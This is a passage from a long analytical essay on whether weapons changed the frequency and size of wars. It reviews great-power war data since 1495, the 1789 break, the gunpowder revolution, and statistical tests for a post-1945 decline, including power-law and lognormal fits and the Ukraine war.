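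Oka and colleagues also consider better weapons as an explanation for the higher number of deaths per fighter in large conflicts, but think civilian deaths are a more likely one. In the war over Biafra, for example, they estimate that 150,000 combatants took part and about 1 million people died. Only 50,000 to 75,000 of the dead were combatants. Most of the others died from famine, food shortages and the collapse of public health. Deaths per fighter in such a war depend heavily on civilians' access to food and medical care, so they are a poor measure of how deadly the weapons were.

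Weapons could still affect the size of the largest war, because a per-capita rate does not measure how deaths are divided among wars. If 10 million people lived in 100,000 separate bands and lost 500 per 100,000 to violence each year, they would suffer 50,000 deaths a year, spread over tens of thousands of raids and ambushes. A state with the same population could lose 50,000 people in a single war in one year. The per-capita rate that year would be the same, but only the state's war would appear in the Correlates of War data.

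A band of 100 cannot lose more than 100 people, whatever weapons its enemies have. Larger wars need larger populations and a way to organize them, and states provided both before guns existed. Oka and colleagues include the An Lushan rebellion in China, from 755 to 763, among the wars with very high civilian losses. Large wars were therefore possible with spears and swords. But bands and villages are too small to test whether guns, bombs or any other weapon made even higher death tolls possible. Testing that requires records of states that fought large wars over a long period as their weapons changed.

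## Great-power wars since 1495

Levy's list is the longest record of wars involving great powers. It runs from the era of pikemen and early cannon to the Vietnam War, so it covers every weapon discussed here except the first guns. Levy concluded from it that wars between great powers had become rarer over five centuries, but more serious in every respect except duration.

### Fewer wars and more deaths

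Goldstein, in *Data Analysis 3*, reprints the full list of 119 wars. In 64 of them, great powers fought on both sides. Sorting those 64 by the century in which they began gives the following picture, with battle deaths among the great powers only:

| Wars starting in | Number | Average length (years) | Average deaths | Median deaths | Largest war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1495–1599 | 27 | 5.2 | 33,000 | 24,000 | 97,000 |
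| 1600–1699 | 17 | 5.9 | 225,000 | 108,000 | 1.2 million |
| 1700–1799 | 10 | 7.7 | 349,000 | 76,000 | 1.3 million |
| 1800–1899 | 5 | 3.2 | 464,000 | 180,000 | 1.9 million |
| 1900–1975 | 5 | 3.2 | 4.3 million | 955,000 | 12.9 million |

The two trends partly cancel each other out. Total deaths in these wars rose from 0.9 million in the first period to 3.8 million in the seventeenth century, then fell to 3.5 million in the eighteenth and 2.3 million in the nineteenth as wars became rarer. They reached 21.7 million in the twentieth century, almost all of them in the two world wars.

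Some of the decline in frequency comes from how Levy drew up the list. Of the 27 wars in the first period, 11 were against the Ottoman Empire, which he stopped counting as a great power in 1699, so its later wars with Austria or Russia don't qualify. He also divided the Thirty Years' War into four wars. Leaving out the wars against the Ottomans and treating the Thirty Years' War as one changes the counts to 16, 10, 10, 5 and 5, a much gentler decline.

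Great powers became less willing or less able to fight each other, but they went on fighting weaker states about as often as before. There were 11 wars in which great powers fought only weaker opponents in the first period, then 12, 7, 15 and 10 in the next four.

The share of time that great powers spent at war also fell. *The Past and Future of War* puts it at 95 percent for the first two centuries after 1500, 71 percent for the eighteenth century, and 29 percent for 1815–1914.

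In *War and Peace*, Levy (2017) put the average at about one great-power war per decade over five centuries and again found a significant decline. He now counts only three in the twentieth century, and arguably none since 1945. The count since 1945 depends on the Korean War, the only later war on the original list. It qualified because Levy had counted China as a great power since 1949, the year before the war began.

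A fall from 27 wars to 5 is unlikely to be due to chance. If great-power wars had started at a constant average rate, a century would have about 13 of them, and only about one century in a hundred would have 5 or fewer. *Great Power Warfare and the Decline of War Question* (2025), a working paper from Royal Holloway in London, tests more formally whether the number of new wars declined. It builds on Levy's data but covers only Western Europe, and it finds a sustained decline that began well before 1945.

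The working paper uses this result to challenge accounts that credit the peace since 1945 to nuclear deterrence alone. The challenge is partly fair. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, for example, lists the coincidence of nuclear weapons with peace among the major powers as one of just two facts supporting the theory that war is rarer when defenders have the advantage, and that coincidence is weaker evidence if peace was already spreading. But an earlier decline doesn't rule out the possibility that nuclear weapons contributed further, and a trend in Western Europe is weak evidence about whether the United States and the Soviet Union would have fought without them. The finding also covers only how often wars began, not how large they were.

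In *The Arc of War*, Levy and Thompson (2012) argue that Europe's rivalries from about 1500 produced larger armies, deadlier weapons and stronger states, each of which encouraged the others, until war between industrialized states cost so much that it became less likely. This may well describe the twentieth century, but it doesn't easily explain the earlier decline, because the number of great-power wars had fallen by more than half before any state was highly industrialized. Levy's original study also found no sign that fighting one war made states reluctant to start another, which is hard to reconcile with any theory that states learn restraint from bloodshed.

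### The break at 1789

The rising death tolls could reflect weapons, larger armies, or both. Cederman, Warren and Sornette tried to separate these explanations by dating the change. They extended Levy's list to 1997 and revised some of the death tolls, giving them 118 wars with at least one major power. They then tested whether the sizes of these wars follow a power law, using a statistic that should stay close to zero if they do, whatever the exponent. The statistic stayed close to zero for all wars with at least 10,000 battle deaths, and they adopted that figure as their threshold.

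Next they divided the wars at 1789, the year of the French Revolution, and used the Hill formula to estimate the tail exponent α for each period. It fell from 1.65 ± 0.10 to 1.35 ± 0.07. Under the earlier exponent, about 5 in 100 wars above the threshold would reach 1 million battle deaths and 1 in 100 would reach 10 million. Under the later one, the figures are 20 in 100 and 9 in 100. If the exponent had been the same in both periods, a gap this wide would have appeared by chance less than once in 200 tries (p = 0.0045).

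A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which does not assume a power law, also showed a difference between the periods (p = 0.022). The test compares the share of wars below each size in the two periods and measures the largest gap.

A difference between the wars before and after a single date could result from the choice of date, so Cederman and colleagues repeated this comparison for every possible year, using the wars of the preceding 75 years and those of the following 75. The difference was statistically significant at the 95 percent level only for cut points between 1780 and 1790. At the 90 percent level, the range widened to 1770–1810 and two weaker shifts appeared: a temporary fall in severity after the Thirty Years' War and a temporary rise toward the War of the Spanish Succession, which began in 1701.

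The moving window provides limited evidence because a 95 percent standard allows a false alarm in 1 of 20 comparisons, and the window makes hundreds of them. Most of these comparisons overlap heavily, but even five independent ones would give a 23 percent chance of at least one false alarm. The test at 1789 is more reliable because the date came from the theory. The data end in 1997, so a 75-year window also can't be centered on any year after 1922, and this part of the study provides no evidence about the effect of nuclear weapons.

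Levy counted only the great powers' dead, whereas Cederman and colleagues wanted to count the dead of all belligerents and took corrected figures from Correlates of War and the Peace Research Institute Oslo. The Second World War has 12.9 million battle deaths on Levy's list and 26.5 million on theirs. Correlates of War starts in 1816, so the definition of a war's size may change soon after the supposed break. The newer sources do not explain the break, however, because it also appears in Levy's own numbers. Applying the Hill formula to them with the same threshold gives α = 1.61 before 1789 and 1.36 after.

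### Why Cederman and colleagues credit mass armies

Cederman and colleagues' explanation is nationalism. Before 1789, European monarchs fought with mercenaries and professional soldiers, paid from taxes that their subjects had little reason to pay willingly. The Revolution made the nation the source of political authority, and in 1793 the new republic called up its population in the *levée en masse*. Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian officer who fought against the French, wrote that war had become the business of a people of thirty million. France's enemies had to raise similar armies or lose. Cederman and colleagues think this strengthened a feedback loop in which each side's mobilization made it easier for the other to mobilize.

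Their best argument against weapons as the cause is the date. Historians usually place the effect of industry on warfare in the later nineteenth century, especially after the American Civil War. Lynch, in *Modern Warfare*, also places mass patriotic armies before industrialized destruction. A window centered on 1785 reaches only to 1860, before the Gatling gun and long before the world wars. French soldiers in the 1790s carried much the same flintlock muskets as in the Seven Years' War. Reforms that began in 1765 had made their field guns lighter and easier to move, but few historians would attribute the scale of the Napoleonic Wars mainly to that.

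Cederman and colleagues divided each war's battle deaths by world GDP per head in the year the war began. They reasoned that this should remove the break if material technology had caused it. The break remained, and it also remained when they divided by world population.

The GDP check was almost certain to come out as it did, because world GDP per head grew only roughly tenfold over the period, while battle deaths in the wars above the threshold range from 10,000 to 26.5 million, a factor of 2,650. Dividing the Second World War's battle deaths by ten still leaves 2.65 million, more than twice the largest entry on Levy's list before 1789.

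The exponent α is even harder to change than this suggests, because dividing the size of every war in a period by the same number leaves it unchanged. Growth in GDP per head can affect α only if GDP per head differs between wars in the same period. It barely grew before 1789 and grew a good deal afterwards, but adjusting for that growth shrinks the small wars of the twentieth century along with the large ones, and many of the small wars drop below the threshold.

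An exaggerated version of the check shows how little this correction affects α. Dividing the deaths in every war since 1900 on Levy's list by ten, while leaving the nineteenth-century wars unchanged, reduces the number of wars above the threshold after 1789 from 18 to 13 but moves α only from 1.36 to 1.37. To bring α back to 1.61, the average war in the tail would have to lie about three times closer to the threshold. Since even a tenfold correction to half the wars has so little effect, the survival of the break is almost no evidence about its cause. Dividing by world population has much the same weakness.

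GDP per head is also a poor measure of weapons. It is a world average, so in 1800 it mostly reflected the harvests of Asian and European peasants. It hardly changed when the French army got a better cannon or when the machine gun arrived. Even a good index of weapons would need some rule for converting lethality into deaths, and dividing deaths by the index assumes that doubling it doubles the deaths in every war.

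Comparing regions is a better test. Using Correlates of War data since 1816, Cederman and colleagues found no detectable difference in the shape of the tail between wars fought in Europe, Asia and the Middle East. If weapons determined that shape, regions with different arsenals should differ. But many armies in Asia and the Middle East bought or copied European weapons, and with so few wars per region, the test could detect only a large difference. The result is also a problem for nationalism as an explanation, because by their own account nationalism spread very unevenly across the world.

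The remaining evidence is the date, which counts against industrial weapons as the original cause but not against a later contribution from them. The date also depends on two conflicts. Levy's list has nine wars above the threshold that began between 1789 and 1899, with α at 1.39. Without the French Revolutionary Wars and the Napoleonic Wars, α would be 1.52. The first mass armies fought these wars, so it would be strange to test the theory without them. Still, the states that fought the century's other European wars could draw on the same nationalism, and those wars stayed far smaller.

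How Levy divides conflicts into wars also matters here. He counts the Napoleonic Wars as one war with 1.9 million battle deaths, although several successive coalitions fought France, with intervals of peace for some of them. He counts the four phases of the Thirty Years' War separately, and together they add up to 2.1 million. If he had counted those phases as one war too, the largest war before the Revolution would have been slightly bigger than the largest one in the century after it.

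### An earlier change around 1600

Dividing the list only at 1789 hides what happened before then. The Hill formula gives these results for all the wars on Levy's list with at least 10,000 battle deaths:

| Wars starting in | Wars in the tail | α |
|---|---|---|
| 1495–1599 | 24 | 1.88 ± 0.18 |
| 1600–1788 | 32 | 1.50 ± 0.09 |
| 1789–1899 | 9 | 1.39 ± 0.13 |
| 1900–1975 | 9 | 1.33 ± 0.11 |

The biggest drop in the exponent, 0.38, comes between the sixteenth century and the two that followed. It is about 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The drop from 1600–1788 to the period from 1789 on is only 0.14, or about 1.1 standard errors. Much of the contrast that Cederman and colleagues found therefore comes from including the sixteenth century in the earlier period. The tail may have grown heavier in stages, one of them starting in 1789.

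Goldstein describes a similar sequence, in which great-power wars killed around 10,000 soldiers a year until the Thirty Years' War. From then until 1815, the worst wars killed about ten times as many, from 88,000 a year in the last phase of the Thirty Years' War to 156,000 in the Napoleonic Wars. The two world wars killed about 2 million a year. By this measure, annual deaths rose about as much proportionally in the early seventeenth century as in 1914, but only by about a quarter from the Seven Years' War to the Napoleonic Wars.

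The early figures may be unreliable. Of the 24 sixteenth-century wars in the tail, four have exactly 24,000 deaths and three have exactly 48,000. These repeats are more likely to come from someone filling gaps with a rule of thumb than from coincidence, and that would make the wars look more alike than they were and push α up. The 1600 cutoff was also chosen after looking at the numbers, and the moving-window test showed no significant shift there. In *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 1* (Russett, Ferguson and colleagues, 2013), the historians Stephen Morillo and Clifford Rogers doubt that the evidence behind *The Arc of War* can support any reliable generalizations, though that book reaches much further back than 1495.

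### Gunpowder and the military revolution

If the change around 1600 is real, gunpowder is an obvious possible cause. Historians have argued about its effects since 1955, when Michael Roberts gave a lecture in Belfast on what he called the military revolution of 1560–1660. His argument started with tactics. Dutch and Swedish commanders trained musketeers to fire in volleys, rank by rank, which required drill, discipline and permanent forces. Armies grew, and governments grew to pay for them.

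Geoffrey Parker argued that fortresses, more than muskets, made European armies grow. Cannon could knock down the high, thin walls of a medieval town, so Italian engineers designed low, thick ramparts with angled bastions, from which defenders could fire along every stretch of wall. A town with these defenses could hold out for months. The attacker had to surround it, dig in, and guard against a relief force, which took more men. Parker estimated that the armed forces of the leading European states grew about tenfold between 1530 and 1710.

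Parker argues that gunpowder made wars larger indirectly, because cannon led to better walls, which led to longer sieges, which required bigger armies. This explanation doesn't require weapons that killed more people per shot, and the figures on Levy's list are compatible with it. Average deaths per great-power war rose about sevenfold from the sixteenth to the seventeenth century, which is less than the growth in armies that Parker reports over a somewhat longer period. Larger armies could account for the whole increase, even if the average soldier was no more likely to be killed.

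Critics accept that armies grew but dispute the reason. Jeremy Black dates the most important growth to after 1660, when governments had already become stronger, so he argues that the state made the large army possible rather than the reverse. John Lynn studied French sieges and found that besieging armies did not grow in step with the new fortifications. He gives more weight to population and wealth. Rogers, who also doubts the data in *The Arc of War*, traces a series of separate military revolutions back to fourteenth-century infantry, before guns mattered much in battle.

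A list of war deaths can't settle this dispute. Levy's begins after guns arrived, and bastioned fortresses, volley fire, permanent armies and heavier taxation spread through the same countries over the same century and a half, so death counts alone can't separate their effects. A heavier tail after 1600 would fit Roberts, Parker and most of their critics equally well, since they all agree that armies grew. If muskets raised deaths by the same proportion in every battle, large or small, α would not change.

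Levy's numbers also leave out many siege deaths, which often came from hunger and disease. They count only great-power soldiers who died in battle or as a result of it, so they exclude civilians who starved in besieged towns and peasants who died after passing armies took their food. If gunpowder did most of its harm by making sieges more common, as Parker's account implies, the numbers omit much of that harm.

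The list does show that gunpowder alone was not enough to produce wars on the scale of the seventeenth century. European armies had guns throughout the first century it covers, yet the largest great-power war of that period killed fewer than 100,000 great-power soldiers. Gunpowder was also not necessary for escalation, if Levy and Thompson are right that warfare accelerated sharply in Mesopotamia some 5,000 years ago, and in the eastern Mediterranean and China in the second half of the first millennium BCE.

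Gunpowder wars could still be very deadly relative to the populations of their time. Levy also gives battle deaths per million Europeans, which add up to about 23,500 for the four phases of the Thirty Years' War. The figure was 16,100 for the Napoleonic Wars, 57,600 for the First World War and 93,700 for the Second. Relative to Europe's population, the First World War, fought with machine guns, heavy artillery and gas, caused about two and a half times as many battle deaths in four years as the Thirty Years' War, fought with muskets and pikes, caused in thirty.

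## Statistical tests for change since 1816

There have been too few great-power wars to settle whether war changed when weapons did, so statisticians have turned to longer lists of wars since about 1816. Most of their tests look for a change in the mid-twentieth century. Their results differ, partly because some tests count wars, others measure battle deaths, and others divide those deaths by world population.

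### Richardson's unchanging process

Richardson used data on wars between states from 1820 to 1945 to claim that wars start at random at a steady average rate (a Poisson process) and that their sizes follow a power law. According to Fagan and colleagues, he put the tail exponent α at about 1.5 for conflicts with more than 1,000 dead and about 2.4 for smaller ones, down to single murders. Both claims describe a stationary process, one whose rules do not change over time.

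Richardson concluded that the variations in his data might be random, but he also saw a hint of decline. According to Spagat and colleagues, one of his models predicted that the number of wars would grow with world population raised to the power 0.57. World population more than doubled over his period, so wars should have become roughly 60 percent more frequent, but they became slightly less frequent. He thought the gap was too small to prove anything. Still, whether a flat count of wars looks like stability or decline depends on how much population growth should have raised it.

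### Clauset's simulated histories

Clauset tested both claims on 95 interstate wars from 1823 to 2003. His estimate of α, 1.53, is almost the same as Richardson's, although his data cover nearly 60 more years. To check the fit, he generated artificial lists of wars from his power law. In 78 percent of the lists, the wars lay farther from the power law than the real wars do, so the real wars look like a typical sample from it. The corresponding figure for the gaps between wars was 13 percent, which is a weaker fit but still well within the usual standard.

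He then asked whether the decades after the Second World War were unusually peaceful. He defined a large war as one with at least 26,625 battle deaths, which covers the top quarter of his list. There were 19 from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and 5 from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years. (The Second World War falls in the earlier period because he dates wars by their first year.)

To see how often chance alone would produce such a lull, Clauset simulated an unchanging process. He kept the years in which the 95 wars began and gave each war a size drawn at random from the 95 recorded sizes, with repeats allowed. About 62 percent of the simulated histories contained a stretch of at least 64 years with no more than 5 large wars. About 11 percent contained a stretch as violent as 1914–1939, when 10 large wars began.

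The 62 percent is the chance of such a peace occurring anywhere in the record, rather than starting around 1940. It is the right figure for someone who noticed the quiet period only after looking at the data. But a researcher who wants to know what nuclear weapons did has a date in mind before looking at the wars. If the 24 large wars had fallen at random over the 181 years, the chance of 5 or fewer landing in 1940–2003 would be about 10 percent. That is above the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance, but it is much weaker support for an unchanging process than 62 percent.

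Clauset also asked how long the peace would have to last before luck became an implausible explanation. He extended his simulations into the future, with new wars occurring at the historical rate, and compared them with a world that continued to have one large war every 12.8 years. It would take about 100 more years for 95 percent of the simulations to contain more large wars than that world. Even if there were no large wars after 2003, this would take only a few decades less. His model gives a 43 percent chance of a war at least as large as the Second World War in any given century.

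He accepts that the rules may have changed after 1945, but argues that the change cannot have been dramatic. However, the rate of large wars fell by half and his test did not detect it, so his conclusion depends on what counts as dramatic. He also suggests that opposite trends may have canceled out, with Europe becoming more peaceful while wars became more common in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia. If that is right, the stability of the world total is partly a coincidence, and we can infer little from it about any single cause, including weapons.

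### Braumoeller, and Cirillo and Taleb

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached a similar result in his book *Only the Dead* (2019). As Spagat and colleagues summarize it, he fitted one power law to the wars up to 1945 and another to the wars since, and could not reject the hypothesis that both have the same slope. He measured size mainly as battle deaths divided by the population of the countries at war, whereas Clauset used the absolute number of battle deaths. Both relied on the Correlates of War list of interstate wars, so their results are not independent.

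Cirillo and Taleb used a much longer record, with 565 wars going back to Boudicca's revolt against the Romans in the first century. They too found no evidence of change, either in how often wars came or in how large they were. To build in a ceiling at world population, they transformed each death toll Y before fitting the tail:

Z = L − H × ln((H − Y) / (H − L))

Here L is the smallest war they count and H is the ceiling. Z goes to infinity as Y approaches H, so they could fit an unbounded power law to Z and then convert the results back to a distribution with a finite mean. With a ceiling of 7.2 billion, a war that killed half of humanity would go from 3.6 billion deaths to about 5 billion on the new scale, but the 16.6 million battle deaths of the Second World War would grow by only about 0.1 percent. The transformation therefore affects predictions of wars far larger than any so far but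 barely changes comparisons of past eras.

In *On the Decline of War*, Spagat and van Weezel (2018) object that Cirillo and Taleb have not let other researchers examine their data. They also argue that analyzing two thousand years of wars together can hide a recent change. Suppose a coin lands heads half the time for 500 flips and only 30 percent of the time for the next 65. On average, it will show about 270 heads, 13 fewer than a fair coin would. A gap of that size is common by chance, so a test of all 565 flips together would usually miss the change. A test comparing the last 65 flips with the first 500 would be far more likely to find it.

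### Dividing by world population

Spagat and van Weezel found almost identical exponents for the two eras, 1.54 for interstate wars up to 1945 and 1.55 for those since. They agree with Clauset that the absolute sizes of interstate wars give no reason to reject an unchanging process. Their own tests instead measure the risk that war poses to an average person in the world. For these tests, they divided battle deaths by world population and added civil wars, using Gleditsch's revised list.

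That list has 362 wars from 1816 to 1945, and two of them, the world wars, each killed at least 499 people per 100,000 of world population. If each of the 212 wars from 1946 to 2007 had the same 2-in-362 chance of being that large, there would be a 31 percent chance that none was. The absence of a third world war is therefore weak evidence of change on its own. Spagat and van Weezel repeated the calculation for every possible size threshold and, with the split at 1945, could not reject an unchanging process at any of them.

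With the split at 1950, they could reject the hypothesis of no change for a wide range of war sizes, often at the 1 percent level. The difference comes largely from the second phase of the Chinese Civil War and the Korean War. Both began between 1945 and the end of 1950, and moving them into the earlier era puts all eight of the largest wars, relative to world population, in that era. The 1950 split is awkward for a question about nuclear weapons because both wars began after Hiroshima, and the Korean War began after the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb in 1949.

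The result also disappears without the division by world population. Stijn van Weezel's later *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) came to the same conclusion with a different method. Including civil wars mattered too, mainly because it supplied more data. Clauset leaves them out because they have different causes and are usually smaller, while Spagat and van Weezel see no theoretical reason to separate them from interstate wars.

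### Searching for the date of a change

Choosing 1945 or 1950 in advance means that a researcher can miss a change at another date. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, let the data pick the date. They used the same 95 interstate wars as Clauset but modeled all of them, not just the 51 in the tail. In their model, the chance that a war kills no more than z people, for z of at least 1,000, is

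F(z) = [ ((z − 1000)/μ)^θ / (1 + ((z − 1000)/μ)^θ) ]^κ

A larger μ makes all wars proportionally larger, apart from the fixed minimum of 1,000. For very large wars, the chance of exceeding z falls as z^(−θ), so θ corresponds to α−1 in a power law with tail exponent α. The third parameter, κ, mostly affects the smaller wars. Nygård and colleagues call it α, but it is not the tail exponent. They looked for the year when a change from one set of parameter values to another would best describe the data.

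They found that the sizes of wars had changed, most likely in 1950. An earlier version of the analysis had pointed to 1965, during the Vietnam War. Hjort described that version in a 2018 blog post for the University of Oslo, and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) reported that Pinker was excited by it. The uncertainty is large, so the difference between the two dates matters less than it seems to. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026), which returns to these results, notes that 1939 and 1965 are also likely candidates.

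*Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* also tries to narrow the range by tracking how often the word "anti-war" appears in the Google Books collection after 1914. The most likely change in those counts is in 1962. Combining them with the data on battle deaths gives 1965, even if the word counts get only a fifth as much weight. But this assumes that vocabulary and battle deaths changed at the same moment, which the paper calls a strong assumption. Because "anti-war" became popular during the protests over Vietnam, its frequency may be weak evidence of when wars became smaller.

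Nygård and colleagues also modeled the smaller wars, which nearly doubled the amount of data and may be why they found a change and Clauset did not. The smaller wars are also the most affected by the 1,000-death minimum and by improvements in military medicine. A change in the whole distribution does not necessarily mean that the very largest wars became less likely.

Fagan and colleagues allowed for any number of changes and did not assume a power law or any other formula. They put the wars in order of their start dates and searched for the way of cutting the list into segments that gives the lowest total:

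total = misfit of each segment, added up + a penalty that grows with the number of cuts

The misfit is low if a single distribution describes all the wars in a segment well. Without the penalty, the search would cut the list into tiny segments. The result depends on the size of the penalty, so Fagan and colleagues ran the search with two different rules for setting it. mBIC rarely misses a real change but sometimes finds false ones. CROPS tries a range of penalties and locates changes more accurately, but finds many false ones when nothing has changed. Fagan and colleagues accept a change with confidence only if both rules find it. If mBIC finds none and CROPS finds more than two, they conclude that there was no change.

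In the Correlates of War data for all types of war, both rules found a change just before the First World War and another just after the Second. The results from Gleditsch's list were less clear, with signs of further changes around 1840 and in the mid-1930s. Dividing by world population added a change in 1994, which was secure in Gleditsch's data but not in Correlates of War. Across all their analyses, the researchers are most confident in the changes around 1910 and 1950 and less confident in those of the 1830s and 1994. The tests found no change in wars in which no state took part.

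The method uses dates only to put the wars in order, so the changes it finds are in the sizes of wars, not in how often they occurred. The dates of these changes are approximate. In tests on artificial lists of 600 events in which α jumped from 2.05 to 2.55 halfway through, the best version of the method missed the true position of the jump by 15 events or more about half the time. In the real data, 15 events would span around six years. The artificial lists were longer than the Correlates of War list, which has 474 wars of all types, and the jump was larger than any that researchers have reported for wars.

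Applying Cirillo and Taleb's transformation made no difference in most of the datasets, but in the combined Correlates of War list it moved the estimated date of the change before the First World War from 1913 to 1936. The transformation barely alters the size of any recorded war, so the two dates must fit almost equally well, which is another sign that the data fix the dates only loosely.

If these changes are real, they describe a violent period of about 40 years with calmer periods on either side. Weapons alone would not explain the later fall in war sizes, because armies kept their machine guns, heavy artillery and bombers after 1950. Part of the fall could also come from decolonization, which largely ended the colonial wars included in the combined list. Losing one type of war can shift the overall distribution even if the others stay the same.

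### Fewer wars after 1950

Spagat and colleagues instead used the Project Mars dataset to study how often wars begin. From 1800 to 1950, conventional wars began at a rate of 1.34 a year. At that rate, about 82 would have begun from 1951 to 2011, but only 49 did. If wars began as a Poisson process with an unchanged rate, the probability of seeing so few would be less than 1 in 10,000.

The evidence of a slowdown is weaker for larger wars. The median number of soldiers killed in action for the whole list of wars is 4,178. Among wars above that median, about 40 were expected to begin after 1950 but 28 did, a shortfall that would occur by chance about 3 percent of the time. Among the largest quarter of wars, Spagat and colleagues found no good evidence of a slowdown, except when they divided deaths by world population.

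Typical wars did not get smaller. About 48 percent of the wars up to 1950 were above the median size, compared with 57 percent of those after it. Project Mars lists 14 wars with more than 100,000 killed in action. Three began before 1900, seven from 1900 to 1950, and four after that, which is about one every 15 years both before and after the 1950 split. The Korean War, which began in 1950, counts as one of the earlier wars. Moving it to the later period makes wars of this size slightly more frequent in the nuclear age than in the 150 years before.

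The strongest result in Project Mars is that small and medium-sized wars became rarer. This seems to conflict with Nygård and colleagues' finding that war sizes fell, but the two studies use different lists of wars. Their interstate list omits many of the small nineteenth-century wars that lower the earlier median in Project Mars.

| Study | Wars | How often wars begin | Absolute size | Size relative to world population |
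|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clauset | Interstate, 1823–2003 | No change found | No change found | Not tested |
| Spagat and van Weezel | Interstate and civil, 1816–2007 | Not tested | No change found | Smaller after 1950, not clearly after 1945 |
| Nygård and colleagues | Interstate, 1823–2003 | Not tested | Changed, most likely in 1950 | Not tested |
| Fagan and colleagues | All types since 1816 | Not tested | Changed around 1910 and 1950 | Similar changes, and another in 1994 |
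| Spagat and colleagues | Conventional, 1800–2011 | Fewer after 1950 | No fall in typical size | Fewer large wars after 1950 |

Spagat and colleagues also tested how much the evidence should sway someone who expected no decline. They started with a range of beliefs centered on the old rate of 1.34 wars a year and updated it using the wars since 1950. The result was a probability of about 99 percent that the rate had fallen below the old one. When they started from the lower rate of 1900–1950 instead, the probability of a fall below that rate was 94 percent. The decline therefore does not depend only on the many small wars of the nineteenth century, though they make it look steeper.

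### How large a change the tests could miss

Failing to find a change means little if the test would usually miss one. Even if Clauset's 51 tail wars were split into equal halves, α would have to shift by roughly 0.3 for the test to detect it. Splitting them at 1945 leaves about 35 wars before and 16 after, so the standard error of the difference is √(0.53²/35 + 0.53²/16), or about 0.16, and the shift needed is 0.31. Cederman and colleagues reported a shift of 0.30 at 1789. With the 1945 split, a test would detect a shift from 1.65 to 1.35 only about half the time.

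A shift toward peace is even harder to detect, because estimates are less precise when the tail is lighter. If α had risen from 1.53 to 1.83 in 1945, making the largest wars far rarer, the test would detect the change only about three times in ten. The near-identical exponents that Spagat and van Weezel found for the two eras are therefore compatible with both no change and a substantial fall in the risk of a world war.

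Spagat and colleagues make the same point with simulations. They drew samples of 50 wars, about three times as many as the tail has had since 1945, from a power law with α = 1.7. In 15 percent of the samples, the estimate of α was below 1.6, which most researchers would call indistinguishable from Clauset's 1.53. Wars with more than 10 million deaths were nearly nine times as common in their samples with α = 1.5 as in those with α = 1.7.

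Tests that count wars have similar limits. Project Mars records about 0.6 wars a year above its median size, and Spagat and colleagues calculate that at this rate their test has less than a 50 percent chance of detecting a 30 percent slowdown. The chance is even lower for the largest quarter of wars.

A change confined to the extreme tail would be very hard to detect. Spagat and van Weezel imagine that wars with more than 5 million battle deaths became practically impossible after 1945, while everything else stayed the same. No war since then has come close to that size, which is consistent with their scenario but only weak evidence for it. Under Clauset's fit, only about 3 in 100 tail wars should exceed 5 million deaths, and there is a 60 percent chance that none of 16 would. Nuclear weapons would most plausibly affect this part of the distribution, either by deterring the largest wars or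 by making them far deadlier.

### Curves that fit equally well

Several researchers, including the economist Rafael González-Val, have supported Richardson's power law, but a good fit does not rule out other heavy-tailed curves. The usual alternative is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of a war's size follows a bell curve. On logarithmic axes, the lognormal's tail gets steeper as wars get larger, while a power law keeps the same slope.

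Spagat and colleagues repeated Clauset's fit and got nearly the same result, with α = 1.51 above 6,525 battle deaths. A standard test for choosing between two models could not distinguish the power law from a lognormal, either in these data or in the Project Mars wars. When the team fitted curves to the full interstate list, a more flexible formula called the generalized gamma fit best and the power law ranked eleventh. This ranking is weaker evidence against Clauset's fit than it may seem, because he never claimed that a power law describes the wars below his threshold.

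The choice between a power law and a lognormal has little effect on estimates within the range of the data but a large effect beyond it. Under Clauset's power law, half of all tail wars exceed about 26,000 battle deaths and one in ten exceeds about 540,000. A lognormal can easily be constructed with nearly the same values, 28,000 and 465,000, and no test with 51 wars could reliably tell the two apart. Yet the power law gives a tail war a 1 in 60 chance of reaching the size of the Second World War, and the lognormal gives it half that. The chance of a tail war reaching 100 million battle deaths is 1 in 160 under the power law and 1 in 500 under the lognormal.

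The gap between the curves keeps growing with war size, so any estimate for a war of a billion deaths depends mostly on which curve the researcher chose. Braumoeller warned that a war deadlier than either world war, and possibly far deadlier, could well happen within his readers' lifetimes. Spagat and colleagues reject this as a prediction because it extends a power law to wars more than ten times as deadly as any since 1945. Their objection is fair, but it applies equally to reassuring forecasts, since extending a lognormal fitted to the same wars is also extrapolation, and neither curve includes any information about what weapons exist.

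The two sides are closer than this exchange suggests. Pinker, the best-known proponent of the view that war has declined, accepts that war sizes have a heavy tail and that a war with 100 million deaths is not astronomically unlikely. Spagat and van Weezel point out that nobody in the debate thinks a truly huge war is impossible or that one is likely soon. The two sides disagree about the exact probability of such a war, which is small and cannot be determined from a few dozen large wars.

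### Where the war in Ukraine fits

The war between Russia and Ukraine is the largest test of these models since they appeared. Uppsala University counted 94,700 deaths in 2025 alone, more than three times Clauset's cutoff for a large war. Under his power law, about a quarter of tail wars cause at least that many deaths. The total since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022 is higher, but its exact value only modestly affects the war's rank. About 1 in 7 tail wars should reach 300,000 deaths, and about 1 in 14 should reach a million.

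In absolute terms, the war is large but not extraordinary. Adding it to Clauset's tail with a death toll anywhere from 94,700 to 300,000 would lower α at most slightly, from 1.53 to about 1.52 or 1.53, which is far inside the margin of error.

The war in Ukraine does not show whether the decline in large wars was real or due to chance. If it is the only large interstate war to have begun from 2004 to 2025, there has been one in 22 years. Over that time, the 1940–2003 rate would produce an average of 1.7 such wars, and the pre-1940 rate would produce 3.5. The probability of one or none is about 49 percent at the lower rate and about 13 percent at the higher rate. Spagat and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the war had almost surely entered the largest quarter of conventional wars since 1800, but they argued that a single war could not reverse the patterns they had found. They still expected the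 next few decades to look more like 1951–2011 than like 1800–1950, though they allowed that the war might mark the end of the decline.

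## Models of why war sizes are heavy-tailed

A list of wars can show that war sizes have a heavy tail, but not why. Several researchers have therefore built simplified models in which wars arise from a few rules, and compared the sizes of those wars with the historical ones. If a model that leaves out weapons produces a heavy tail, weapons aren't needed to explain it. We can also ask which of a model's parameters a new weapon would change, and whether that would affect the scale, shape or ceiling of the distribution.

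### States as a pile of sand

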